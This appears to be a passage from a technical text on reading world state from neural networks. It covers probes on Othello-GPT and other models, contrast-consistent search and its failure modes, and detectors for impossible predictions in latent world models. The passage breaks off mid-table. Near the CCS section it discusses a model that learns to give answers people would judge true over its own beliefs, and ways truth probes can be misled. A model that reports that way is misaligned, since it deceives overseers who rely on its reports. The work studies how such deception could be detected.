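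Vafa and colleagues inferred from the routes that even the random-walk network was very far from recovering the street map. Beckmann and colleagues examined the same network's activations and found a faithful map in them. They could identify nearly every intersection from them, and a probe that read the activations correctly predicted where a given turn would lead in 89 percent of cases. When they edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, the network usually chose the right turn for the new position.

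They then examined 146 pairs of histories from the compression test. The network had located both histories at the correct intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed. The failures arose later, during the continuations. In a further experiment, they kept the histories fixed and changed only the destination. Compression precision fell from 0.98 for destinations up to four moves away to 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away, while the network still located both histories correctly in 99.8 percent of cases. Longer continuations offer more chances to fail, but the rate of illegal turns also rose, from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand moves.

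Beckmann and colleagues attribute these errors to how the network stores its position. Thousands of intersections share a small part of its latent space, so their representations overlap. The signal for the true position weakens when a taxi has made many turns but is still far from its destination, which rarely happens in the training data. The signal for another intersection can then override it, and the network makes a turn that would be legal at that intersection. Repeated detours create the same situation by pushing the taxi away from its destination. Strengthening the correct position signal throughout the tests raised compression precision from 0.52 to 0.69 and success under adversarial detours from 63 to 72 percent, which suggests that the map itself is not the main problem.

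The noise-matched control could not exclude this kind of error. The contradictions in the random-walk network's routes are real, and a passenger would still end up in the wrong place, but the fault lies mostly in keeping track of the position and not in the map. For the networks trained on efficient routes, however, the same kind of probe predicted where a turn would lead in only 24 percent of cases for the shortest-paths network and 12 percent for the noisy one, partly because even their current position was hard to read. The probe results for these two networks agree with their poor scores on compression, distinction and detours.

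## Reading the state from a network's activations

Probes on the taxi network's activations revealed a largely accurate map, even though the network produced contradictory routes. Such results can help locate a fault, but they are easy to overrate.

### Training and testing a probe

Suppose we want to know whether the delivery robot's network represents which room the parcel is in. At each step of many deliveries, we record the activations x at one layer and the parcel's true location. We then train the probe to predict the location from x. A linear probe gives each room r a vector of weights w_r, scores the room by the dot product w_r · x, and converts the scores into probabilities. Training changes the probe's weights but not the robot's network. We then test the probe on deliveries outside its training data. If it predicts the location well, the activations contain information about the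 parcel's location in a form the probe can read.

Comparing the probe's output with the parcel's true location reveals false claims, and comparing it with the robot's report reveals mismatches between the robot's activations and its answers. We can also compare the outputs of several probes to look for contradictions. A single probe that divides a total probability of one among the rooms cannot give two rooms a high probability, even if the activations contain conflicting information. Separate yes-or-no probes for each room can place the parcel in two rooms, but their errors can also look like contradictions. If each probe is wrong 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, then in a building with ten rooms, at least two probes will answer "yes" in about 35 percent of cases in which the network represents a single, correct location.

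Probes are poorly suited to finding unsuspected gaps. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a probe can only find concepts that somebody has already defined and labelled. For example, nobody would train a probe for door B's badge requirement without suspecting that it mattered.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known example of this method uses the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The state of the board can therefore be calculated from the list of moves, but it can't be read directly from the list. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network, Othello-GPT, on such lists without showing it a board or the rules.

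After the network trained on 20 million random games, its preferred next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorising games could not explain this, because when the researchers removed every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate on the usual test games was still 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47 percent of the time. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer, in percent.

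| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Nonlinear | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

The nonlinear probe, a network with one hidden layer, recovered the board almost perfectly, whereas the linear probe did little better on the trained network than on an untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network does not represent the board in a simple linear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later showed that linear probes work if the labels record whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than its colour. A probe may therefore fail even though the network represents the state, because the labels categorise the state differently from the network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World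 Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiment to seven language models and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

### Editing the represented board

An accurate probe does not show that the network uses the information. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the represented board and checked whether the predicted moves changed with it. They chose one tile, such as E6, and a new state for it, such as black instead of white. They then adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read the new board B′:

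x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's output, L measures how far that output is from B′, and α sets the size of each step. Unlike probe training, this procedure keeps the probe fixed and changes the activations to bring the probe's output closer to B′. After a single edit, the next layer could restore the old colour from the unedited activations of earlier moves, so they repeated the edit at every later layer.

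For an edited board with N legal moves, the error count was the number of illegal moves among the network's N most likely moves plus the number of legal moves left out. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12 over 1,000 positions that can occur in a game, and from 2.59 to 0.06 over another 1,000 that no legal game can reach. The network could not have memorised the right moves for impossible boards, so the second result is strong evidence that it calculates its moves from the represented board.

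The probe can also help locate a fault. If the network chooses an illegal move, we can check whether the move would be legal on the board that the probe reads. If it would, the network has probably misrepresented the board. If not, the fault is more likely in how the network chooses a move from the board.

### What probe accuracy can hide

The linear probe on the untrained network in the table was right about 73 percent of the time, because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. Without this baseline, the linear probe's 80 percent accuracy on the trained network might have looked like evidence that the network had learned to represent the board.

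A powerful probe may also calculate the state itself instead of reading it from the activations. If the activations stored only the list of moves, a large enough probe could learn to work out the board from them. In Othello-GPT, the nonlinear probe probably did a small part of the calculation, combining who owns each disc with whose turn it is to get the disc's colour. The same kind of probe was wrong 25 percent of the time on the untrained network, so the probe did not do the whole calculation.

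John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another safeguard, the control task, in 2019. They gave each word in a vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict the labels, which it could do only by memorising each word's label. For the robot, we could assign a random colour to each square metre of floor. If a probe predicts these colours as accurately as it predicts rooms, its success with rooms is no evidence that the network groups positions by room. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies "selectivity".

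Class imbalance can also make a probe's accuracy misleading, and comparing the probe with a simple baseline can reveal this. If three of a building's 100 objects are in the lab, a baseline that always answers "not in the lab" is 97 percent accurate, but its recall, the share of objects in the lab that it finds, is zero. Reporting recall and precision, the share of "in the lab" answers that are correct, is therefore better than reporting accuracy alone.

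### Objects in boxes

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models keep a running record of a changing world. Each text described seven boxes, listed operations such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". There were 100 possible objects.

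If a model updates a global state as it reads, its activations at the final word should encode where every object is. Tang and colleagues trained one linear probe per object to choose among the seven boxes and "not present". For CodeLlama-13B, accuracy on objects mentioned in the text stayed below 30 percent, where chance was about 12 percent. Probes that only classified whether an object was in the box being asked about reached almost 90 percent, where chance was about 50 percent. The larger Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

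The model might instead have updated its representation of each box as it read about that box. To test this, the researchers applied yes-or-no probes at the box number in each operation. The first two rows of the table give these results, and the third gives the result at the end of the question.

| Model and position | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in each operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
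| Llama-3.1-70B, box number in each operation | 85% | 51% | 15% |
| CodeLlama-13B, end of the question | 89% | 63% | 57% |

The first and third rows have similar accuracy but differ more clearly in the other columns. Accuracy of 88 percent can be very uninformative. If the figures in the first row all describe the same 1,000 cases, and the object is in the box in 45 of them, the probe finds 13 of the 45 and wrongly reports an object in 87 other cases. It is right 881 times, whereas always answering "no" would be right 955 times.

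Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant information from the whole text in parallel once the question identifies the relevant box, rather than building up a global state while reading. If so, a check that compares probe outputs for different boxes would detect little before a question is asked. Contradictions between a model's answers may then appear only as the model assembles each answer separately.

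The negative result is limited by the probes, which were linear and read one position at a time. The Othello results show that a linear probe can miss a state that the network represents in another way. The models also did the task poorly with the prompts used for probing. Even with empty boxes excluded, CodeLlama listed exactly the right contents in at most 28.5 percent of cases. Newer or more capable models may keep a better record of the boxes' contents.

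The researchers' account of how the models handle removals has stronger support because they tested it by intervention. Probes could read a "removed" signal at both the object's name and the box number, and more accurately at the box number. Erasing the signal at the object's name brought the removed object back into the answer, but erasing it at the box number did not, so the models apparently don't use the clearer signal. The signal at the object's name suppresses that object in every box, regardless of which box the text removes it from.

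This predicts that a model will wrongly leave a hat out of Box 3 if the text puts it there and then includes the instruction "Remove the hat from Box 0". CodeLlama made this error in 84 percent of such cases and Llama in 49 percent. Erasing the signal at the best layer restored the missing object in 66 percent of CodeLlama's failures and 59 percent of Llama's.

### Corrupted steps that leave the answer unmarked

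In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) used probes to look for conflicts between a model's activations and its answers. They wrote arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one, for instance by adding one or multiplying by ten. They trained linear probes on activations from five model configurations in the Qwen and Llama families to distinguish corrupted contexts from clean ones.

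A probe's AUC for detecting corruption is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen corrupted example higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best probe for each model had an AUC between 0.985 and 0.997. The same probes could not predict whether the corruption would lead to a wrong final answer, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.53. The models' stated confidence did not predict wrong answers either, because it took only two values and answers were wrong about equally often at each. The four configurations without extended reasoning never used hedging language.

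Goel and colleagues describe this as a model detecting an error internally without reporting it in its output. Two controls support the claim that the probes detect something general. Keeping all versions of a test problem out of the training data changed the AUC by at most 0.003, and the AUC stayed above 0.91 for a type of error that was absent from the probe's training data.

Another of their results weakens the case for the word "knowing". A probe on the average of the initial word vectors, before any layer had processed them, already had an AUC of about 0.91. At that point the network cannot have checked any arithmetic, so much of the signal must come from which words and digits appear in the text. The researchers acknowledge that clean and corrupted contexts differ in such surface features. The failure to predict wrong answers is also less certain than the detection result. The models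 solved only 23 to 31 percent of the clean problems, and corruption lowered this by 4 to 8 percentage points, so corruption probably turned few right answers into wrong ones.

The researchers also had the models regenerate the corrupted step whenever the probe fired. This reduced the share of error cases in which the probe fired from at least 96 percent to between 32 and 39 percent, but it made correct answers wrong almost as often as it corrected wrong ones. As the paper notes, a probe can therefore read the signal even if the signal is not the immediate cause of the wrong answer.

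### A verdict lost at the final threshold

A mismatch between a probe and a model's answer can sometimes be detected without the probe. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked language models whether a conclusion followed from given premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "yes" every time, but a linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964.

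Villuri and colleagues traced where the information was lost. Before answering, a language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. The researchers subtracted the score for "no" from the score for "yes" and found that this margin alone separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. Valid conclusions usually had larger margins, but every margin was above zero, so the model always chose "yes". The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

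Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. The researchers chose the new threshold using other logical structures, and placing it at the median margin worked equally well. Four worked examples in the prompt gave almost the same accuracy, mainly because they also moved the margins towards zero. Neither method needs access to the activations.

The researchers repeated the comparison with larger models and with a maze task, in which the model had to judge where an ant would end up after a series of moves.

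| Task and model | Answers | Margin (AUC) | Probe (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Qwen3-0.6B | always "yes" | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Logic, Qwen3-4B | 93.2% correct | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Logic, Qwen3-8B | 84.8% correct | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Short mazes, Qwen3-0.6B | always "yes" | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Long mazes, Qwen3-0.6B | always "yes" | 0.538 | 0.581 |

Internal access is worthwhile when the probe clearly outperforms the margin. The short mazes are the best example in the table, because the activations contain information about the ant's position that is mostly missing from the output scores. In the long mazes both measures are close to chance, so there is little for any linear probe to recover. For the larger models on the logic task, the margin contains almost everything the probe finds, though a probe still gave the right verdict on 63 percent of the 82 questions that the 4B model got wrong.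 The 8B model's lower accuracy came mainly from 113 responses that contained neither "yes" nor "no".

The probe succeeded on the logic task partly because many false conclusions were implausible on their own. When the researchers removed the premises, its AUC fell only from 0.962 to 0.817. For conclusions that swapped the roles of two things while using the same words, the AUC fell from 0.915 to 0.592, which is better evidence of reasoning from the premises.

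Goel and colleagues compared their probes with several measures of uncertainty in the model's output, but not with the margin on a direct question such as "Is the previous step correct?" That comparison would show whether their gap also closes without access to the model's internals.

### Contrast-consistent search

The probes discussed so far learn from labels, so somebody has to know the true state. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which replaces the labels with the negation rule.

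For each yes-or-no question, CCS builds a contrast pair. One text answers the question with "yes" and the other answers it with "no". The method records the activations for both texts and subtracts the average of all the "yes" activations from each "yes" vector, and likewise for "no". This makes it harder for the probe simply to detect the last word. The probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no". Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs:

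L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
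| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checks whether the result is above 0.5. The loss does not determine whether a result above 0.5 means "yes" or "no", so Burns and colleagues scored both interpretations against the true labels and reported the better score.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was 71.2 percent accurate. The models' own answers were 67.2 percent accurate after a correction for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7 percent. Misleading prompts also seemed to affect CCS less. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the accuracy of CCS on its activations stayed at about 83 percent.

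### Arbitrary features satisfy the loss

The last two rows of the table show that a pair has zero loss whether the probe answers "yes" or "no". Nothing in the loss connects the choice for one question with the choice for another. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a proof. Take any feature h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, and define a probe by p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence loss is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero. The probe is therefore optimal even if h has nothing to do with truth.

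Their second theorem covers probes that are not perfectly confident. Starting from any probe, we can reverse its answers to any subset of questions by subtracting both probabilities from one. For example, (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8). The consistency loss is 0.01 in both cases. The confidence loss also stays the same in a corrected version that treats probabilities near zero and near one alike. So for every possible set of answers, some probe gives those answers with the same loss as the original.

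The theorems do not show that a linear probe can express all these answers or that training will find them, but the experiments showed that training can find the wrong feature. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. On the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, CCS then did no better than chance at predicting whether a review was positive, and many of its probes identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

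In a subtler test, the prompt only explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies but still classified other topics well. The probes differed only in their random starting weights. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most and ignores the negation rule, often made the same predictions as CCS. The predictions evidently depended less on the consistency loss than on how the pairs were constructed.

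### Later work on the method

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, explain part of this behaviour. When they removed the confidence loss, accuracy on five datasets fell from between 87 and 100 percent to between 60 and 70 percent. Accuracy did not recover when they used another method to stop the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. The confidence loss therefore has another effect. It pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a great deal, which helps when truth is the most prominent difference between the two texts but misleads the probe when another difference is more prominent.

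They replace the loss with a calculation that has an exact solution. For a direction θ of length one, the calculation adds up the products (θ · x⁺)(θ · x⁻) over all pairs. The sum is strongly negative if the two texts in each pair lie far apart on opposite sides of zero. The solution is a full set of perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the pairs contrast along it. If one direction stands out, the pairs probably isolate a single feature.

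On a dataset about likely causes and effects, two directions stood out. The first separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones. The second predicted the correct answers with 70 percent accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS probe. Finding both directions helps diagnose an ambiguous dataset, but the researchers could not tell from the eigenvalues which one represented truth and had to look at examples and labels.

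Other attempts to fix or replace CCS have had mixed results. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and normalises each group separately, to reduce the influence of prominent features other than truth. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) instead searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. It did much better than CCS on three benchmarks, scoring 91 percent against 63 percent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

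*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods, including CCS and a less compute-intensive relative of the label-search method, under harder conditions. Some datasets contained a feature more prominent than truth, some had almost no false examples, and one mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no agreed answer. No method did reliably well on any of these challenges. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

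### Why more consistency rules may not be enough

Adding more rules to CCS, such as implication and mutual exclusion, would exclude features like the number of letters in a question. But Farquhar and colleagues expect such methods to remain vulnerable, because representing what other people believe is also useful to a language model, and those beliefs can be consistent too.

The delivery robot has the same problem if its network represents both where the parcel is and where the clerk's sheet places it. Placing the parcel in the mail room and not in the lab is as consistent as the reverse. Every rule about rooms applies equally to both, so consistency alone cannot identify what a model believes, and a search for consistent features could return the clerk's version.

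To tell the versions apart, we need evidence from outside the rules. We could use questions whose answers we know, as long as the clerk's sheet has wrong answers to some of them. We could also edit each representation, as in the Othello experiment, and see which edit changes where the robot goes.

Rewarding correct reports does not guarantee an honest agent either. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method can guarantee one if its feedback depends only on the agent's behaviour, even if that feedback is perfect during training. The agent may instead learn to give the answers people would judge true, which differ from its own beliefs whenever people are mistaken.

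## Impossible predictions and states the agent never observed

Probes read what a network represents about the present. An agent that plans must also predict the results of actions it has not taken, and many agents make these predictions entirely in latent space. These predictions can be wrong in ways that probing the agent's representation of the present would not reveal.

### Encoder, transition function and rollout

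An agent of this kind has an encoder, which turns the observation oₜ (often with a few earlier ones) into a latent state zₜ. It also has a transition function f, which takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. To look further ahead, the agent feeds each prediction back in:

ẑₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ), ẑₜ₊₂ = f(ẑₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁), and so on

This chain of predictions is called a rollout. A planner compares the rollouts of many possible action sequences. In the experiments in *No Gaussian Required* (Boylan and Hokamp, 2026), the planner samples 300 sequences, keeps the 30 whose rollouts end closest to the goal in latent space, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. The model receives no new observations during a rollout, so an early error affects every later step.

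Impossible predictions and missing variables need different checks. The delivery robot might predict that driving forward will put it inside a wall, which is impossible. Or its latent state might lack a variable, such as whether door B is locked. Its predictions could then all look reasonable but leave out something that determines whether the plan works.

### MEND and the set of reachable states

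Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, define the first fault by what the world allows. Let R(z) be the set of states that some action can lead to from z, and R(z, a) the set that action a can lead to. A prediction is a "latent hallucination" if it lies outside R(z, a). There are two ways for this to happen:

- **Unreachable state:** no action leads there. The robot predicts that it will be inside the wall.
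- **Incorrect action outcome:** another action leads there, but not the one taken. The robot commands a turn into the lab and predicts that it will be in the mail room.

Nobody can list R(z) for a world made of images, so MEND learns it approximately from real transitions. It adds random noise to the latent state that actually followed z and trains a second network to estimate how to undo the noise. This network learns the score, which points in the direction that most quickly makes a predicted state more probable as a successor of z. If a prediction lies at distance r from the nearest reachable state and the noise has a small standard deviation σ, the score points towards that state and has a length of about r/σ².

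The researchers use the same score vector to detect, locate and correct faults. They detect a fault from the vector's length, because a longer vector means a less plausible prediction. The latent state consists of 196 smaller vectors, each describing one patch of the image, so the length of the score in each patch shows where the fault is. Adding σ² times the score to the prediction corrects it, since σ² × r/σ² = r is the distance to the nearest reachable state. Training requires no examples of errors, although they use predictions known to be correct to put the detection score on a standard scale.

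They tested MEND on an existing world model in two simulated navigation tasks. The baseline fits a single bell-shaped distribution to valid states.

| | Wall | PointMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, MEND (AUC) | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Detection, baseline (AUC) | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Locating wrong patches (area under precision–recall curve, chance 0.50) | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Error removed by one correction | 6.4% | 3.0% |
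| Predictions improved by one correction | 98.5% | 99.5% |

The detection scores only approximate the definition. Alrasheed and colleagues could not observe the reachable set, so they counted a prediction as hallucinated if its error was above the median. This is a reasonable substitute in their deterministic simulators, where each action has one correct outcome. In a world with chance events, this test would also count valid alternative futures as hallucinations.

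MEND as tested also ignores the action, so it cannot identify a prediction as the wrong outcome for the action taken. The researchers tried a detector that infers the action from the two latent states and compares it with the action taken, but its AUC was 0.49, no better than chance. They attribute this to the world model receiving the action as an input, which makes even its wrong predictions tend to look like results of that action.

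Correction is also inherently limited because it can move a prediction back to the reachable set but does not determine which reachable state is the true one. On Wall, correcting every step of a rollout reduced the error by 8.2 percent at the first step and 3.5 percent at the ninth. The benefit of correcting only the first step disappeared immediately. The researchers did not test whether these corrections help an agent choose better actions.

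### Impossible predictions and thin data

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trace such failures to situations that are rare in the training data. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and found faults at each stage. The encoder may encode the scene incorrectly, for instance by giving an unfamiliar maze the walls of a maze from the training data. The transition function may ignore the action. A rollout may drift into an impossible event, such as a ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

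Three signals can predict these failures without labels. The first is how much a predicted latent state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The second is how much the prediction shifts in the later steps of its computation, and the third is how much it varies with the random seed. After an adjustment for how much movement each task involves, each signal's correlation with rollout quality had an absolute value of about 0.80.

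The signals can also guide data collection. Hansen and Wang let the agent seek out situations where its world model seemed unreliable and trained on 50 of the resulting trajectories for each of ten new tasks. The average planning score rose from 0.276 to 0.325. Trajectories from human players or expert programs gave 0.362, and random actions gave 0.228. Each score is based on three episodes per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

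### Tests of surprise

Another check tests whether a world model's predictions rule out impossible events. Boylan and Hokamp measure the prediction error, which is the distance between the predicted next latent state and the encoding of what really happened. They then corrupt the same clip, either by replacing the action with one from another clip, so the prediction should no longer match the real outcome, or by keeping the prediction while replacing the real outcome with a state from another clip, as if the scene had jumped. The surprise ratio is the error on the corrupted clip divided by the error on the real one.

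One study compared two ways of preventing a network from mapping every observation to the same vector. SIGReg pushes the latent states towards a bell-shaped distribution, and AC-MTM trains the network to identify the action linking two successive states. In PushT the agent pushes a T-shaped block, and in Cube a robot arm moves a cube.

| Task and training method | Swapped action | Impossible jump | Planning success |
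|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, SIGReg | 152× | 1,246× | 93.2% |
| PushT, AC-MTM | 9.6× | 40× | 86.7% |
| Cube, SIGReg | 274× | 835× | 66.2% |
| Cube, AC-MTM | 82× | 434× | 78.8% |

In every row, the error was larger on the corrupted version for at least 99.95 percent of clips. Each ratio divides the error on the corrupted version by the network's own normal error, so the SIGReg networks' higher ratios don't show that they understand the tasks better. If two networks both have an error of 2 on an impossible jump, but their normal errors are 0.002 and 0.05, their ratios are 1,000 and 40. That difference comes entirely from their errors on ordinary transitions. On Cube, the network with the lower ratios planned better.

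The test is also fairly easy, because a state from another clip may differ from the real one in many ways at once. A network could pass it and still fail to detect a subtler impossibility, such as the robot moving through a closed door.

### Heat and hidden rice

A network can pass all these tests and still lack a variable, because its predictions may all look possible. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied this fault with a robot arm and two cooking tasks. They distinguish an estimation gap, where the agent cannot tell from its observations whether the situation is unsafe now, from a prediction gap, where it can recognise a failure once it happens but cannot foresee it.

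In the test of the estimation gap, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. An ordinary camera shows temperature poorly. Over 20 trials, a safety controller built on a camera-only world model left the pan on the hotplate 85 percent of the time, while one that also had an infrared camera always lifted it.

For the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. The camera shows spills but not what is inside the bottle. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted a spill with a probability below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model with a touch sensor made this mistake once.

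Their first diagnostic is the mutual information between an observation X and the label Y, "safe" or "unsafe":

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation, and H(Y | X) is what remains afterwards. The difference between them, divided by H(Y), is the share of uncertainty that the observation removes. If a fifth of all cases are unsafe, for example, H(Y) is 0.72 bits. The researchers cannot compute H(Y | X) directly, so they train a linear probe on the encoded observation and use its average prediction loss instead. If that loss is 0.56 bits, the observation removes at least 0.16 of the 0.72 bits, or 22 percent, since a better probe might have a lower loss.

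| Task and sensor | Share of uncertainty removed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, camera | 0.22 | 87% | 63% |
| Wax, infrared | 0.80 | 97% | 98% |
| Wax, both | 0.85 | 98% | 99% |
| Rice, camera | 0.96 | 99% | 99% |
| Rice, touch | 0.22 | 84% | 69% |
| Rice, both | 0.97 | 99.5% | 99% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on safe cases and the accuracy on unsafe cases, so random guessing would score 50 percent. The camera's accuracy on wax is fairly high, at 87 percent, but the other two measures show the estimation gap. None of the three measures shows the prediction gap in the rice task, because they concern only the present.

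The second diagnostic therefore runs the world model 16 steps ahead and checks whether it classifies the outcome correctly. On wax, the camera-only model wrongly predicted an unsafe outcome in 14.9 percent of cases, against 0.4 percent with infrared. On rice, the two models' overall F1 scores were almost identical, at 0.988 and 0.991, and the gap appeared only in the cases where they disagreed. The model with the touch sensor was right in about 75 percent of those cases. Finding them requires a second model with the extra sensor.

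A missing variable can badly distort an agent's behaviour. In one simulation, a vehicle heats up inside a hot region, but its camera shows the damage only after the vehicle leaves. A controller with infrared drove out before overheating. The camera-only controller learned to stay in the hot region, where it never saw any damage.

### Absent or merely hard to decode

A probe may fail to find a variable because the sensors never captured the information or because the encoder discarded it. The latent state may also contain the variable in a form that the probe cannot read, as with the linear probes on Othello-GPT.

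Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, separate these possibilities in worlds simple enough to control completely. They call a latent world model faithful if it meets two conditions. Let r(s) be the latent state that the encoder produces when the world is in state s. First, different world states must produce different latent states, so no information is lost. Second, for every state s and action a,

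f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

where f is the world's true transition function and f̂ the learned one. In other words, encoding the present and predicting forward must give the same result as letting the world move and then encoding it.

A variable can be present but hard to read. In one experiment, the five numbers that describe a cart with a pole balanced on it were passed through a fixed, exactly reversible scrambling function. A linear probe recovered the original numbers poorly, while a nonlinear probe recovered them perfectly. The scrambling also affected learning. LeWM, a world model trained only to predict its own latent states, supported successful control when its input had at most one layer of scrambling. Control failed with two or three layers, although the input still contained all the information.

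The cart's velocity is truly missing from a single image. When LeWM and another model, TD-MPC2, received only one image at a time, the error in decoding velocity was about 130 percent of the error of a control trained on shuffled labels. It fell to 10 or 11 percent with three images, and to between 1 and 2 percent when the true velocity was supplied.

Supplying a missing variable and checking whether predictions improve is a useful test, but not a decisive one. The researchers measured how closely a ten-step rollout matched the latent states encoded from what actually happened, with 100 percent being a perfect match. Adding velocity raised the score from 30 to 81 percent for TD-MPC2 but lowered it from 64 to 38 percent for DreamerV3, a third model.

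Measuring success at the task cannot replace these tests. One version of TD-MPC2 earned a reward of 865, close to the 878 it earned when given the true state, although its 30-step rollouts matched at only 5 percent. LeWM's ten-step rollouts from images matched at 97 percent, but its reward was 151.

Under some conditions, training provably recovers the true variables. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves that one training method does so, up to a rotation, if the variables are independent and follow bell-shaped distributions. The rotation can mix temperature and position in every coordinate. *DSReg* (2026) points out that no criterion based only on the distribution of latent states can undo this mixing, because a round cloud of points looks the same after it is rotated. A linear probe that uses all the coordinates can still read the temperature, but someone inspecting the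 coordinates one at a time could think it is missing. Neither the training method nor the probe helps if hot and cold wax produce the same image.

### Worlds that no inspection can tell apart

When the observations themselves lack the information, there is a limit that no better probe can overcome:

1. An agent's weights, activations and memory depend only on how it started, what it did, what it observed and any random numbers it used.
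2. Suppose two worlds give identical observations for every action the agent has taken, and the agent starts in the same way in both.
3. Its weights, activations and memory are then the same in both worlds.
4. Any test that examines only the agent must therefore give the same result in both.
5. So no such test can tell which world the agent is in.

Imagine two buildings that differ only in that door B needs a badge after six in the evening in one of them. If the robot has only ever worked in the daytime, its network and memory are identical in both buildings. A check of the robot cannot correctly report a gap in one and no gap in the other. (Where chance is involved, the worlds need only give every sequence of observations the same probability. A check then gives each possible result equally often in both.)

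*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that recorded data can leave two worlds indistinguishable in this way for two reasons. Nobody may have tried the action that would reveal the difference. Or the people who chose the actions may have known something that the recordings omit, which can hide the difference even if the data include every action. For example, if staff only try door B when they have a badge, a robot that learns from records that omit the badge will see the door open every time.

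An agent cannot tell some worlds apart, whatever it does. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (Shaw, Manderson and colleagues, 2026) gives a pair of such worlds, each with three states, which we can call home, middle and far. The agent can sense only whether it is at home, so middle and far look the same. It can return home or "float", which moves it at random. Each cell in the table gives the probabilities of floating to home, middle and far, in that order. The first world comes directly from the paper, and the second comes from applying the paper's transformation and relabelling the states to ease comparison.

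| Float from | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.526, 0.074 |
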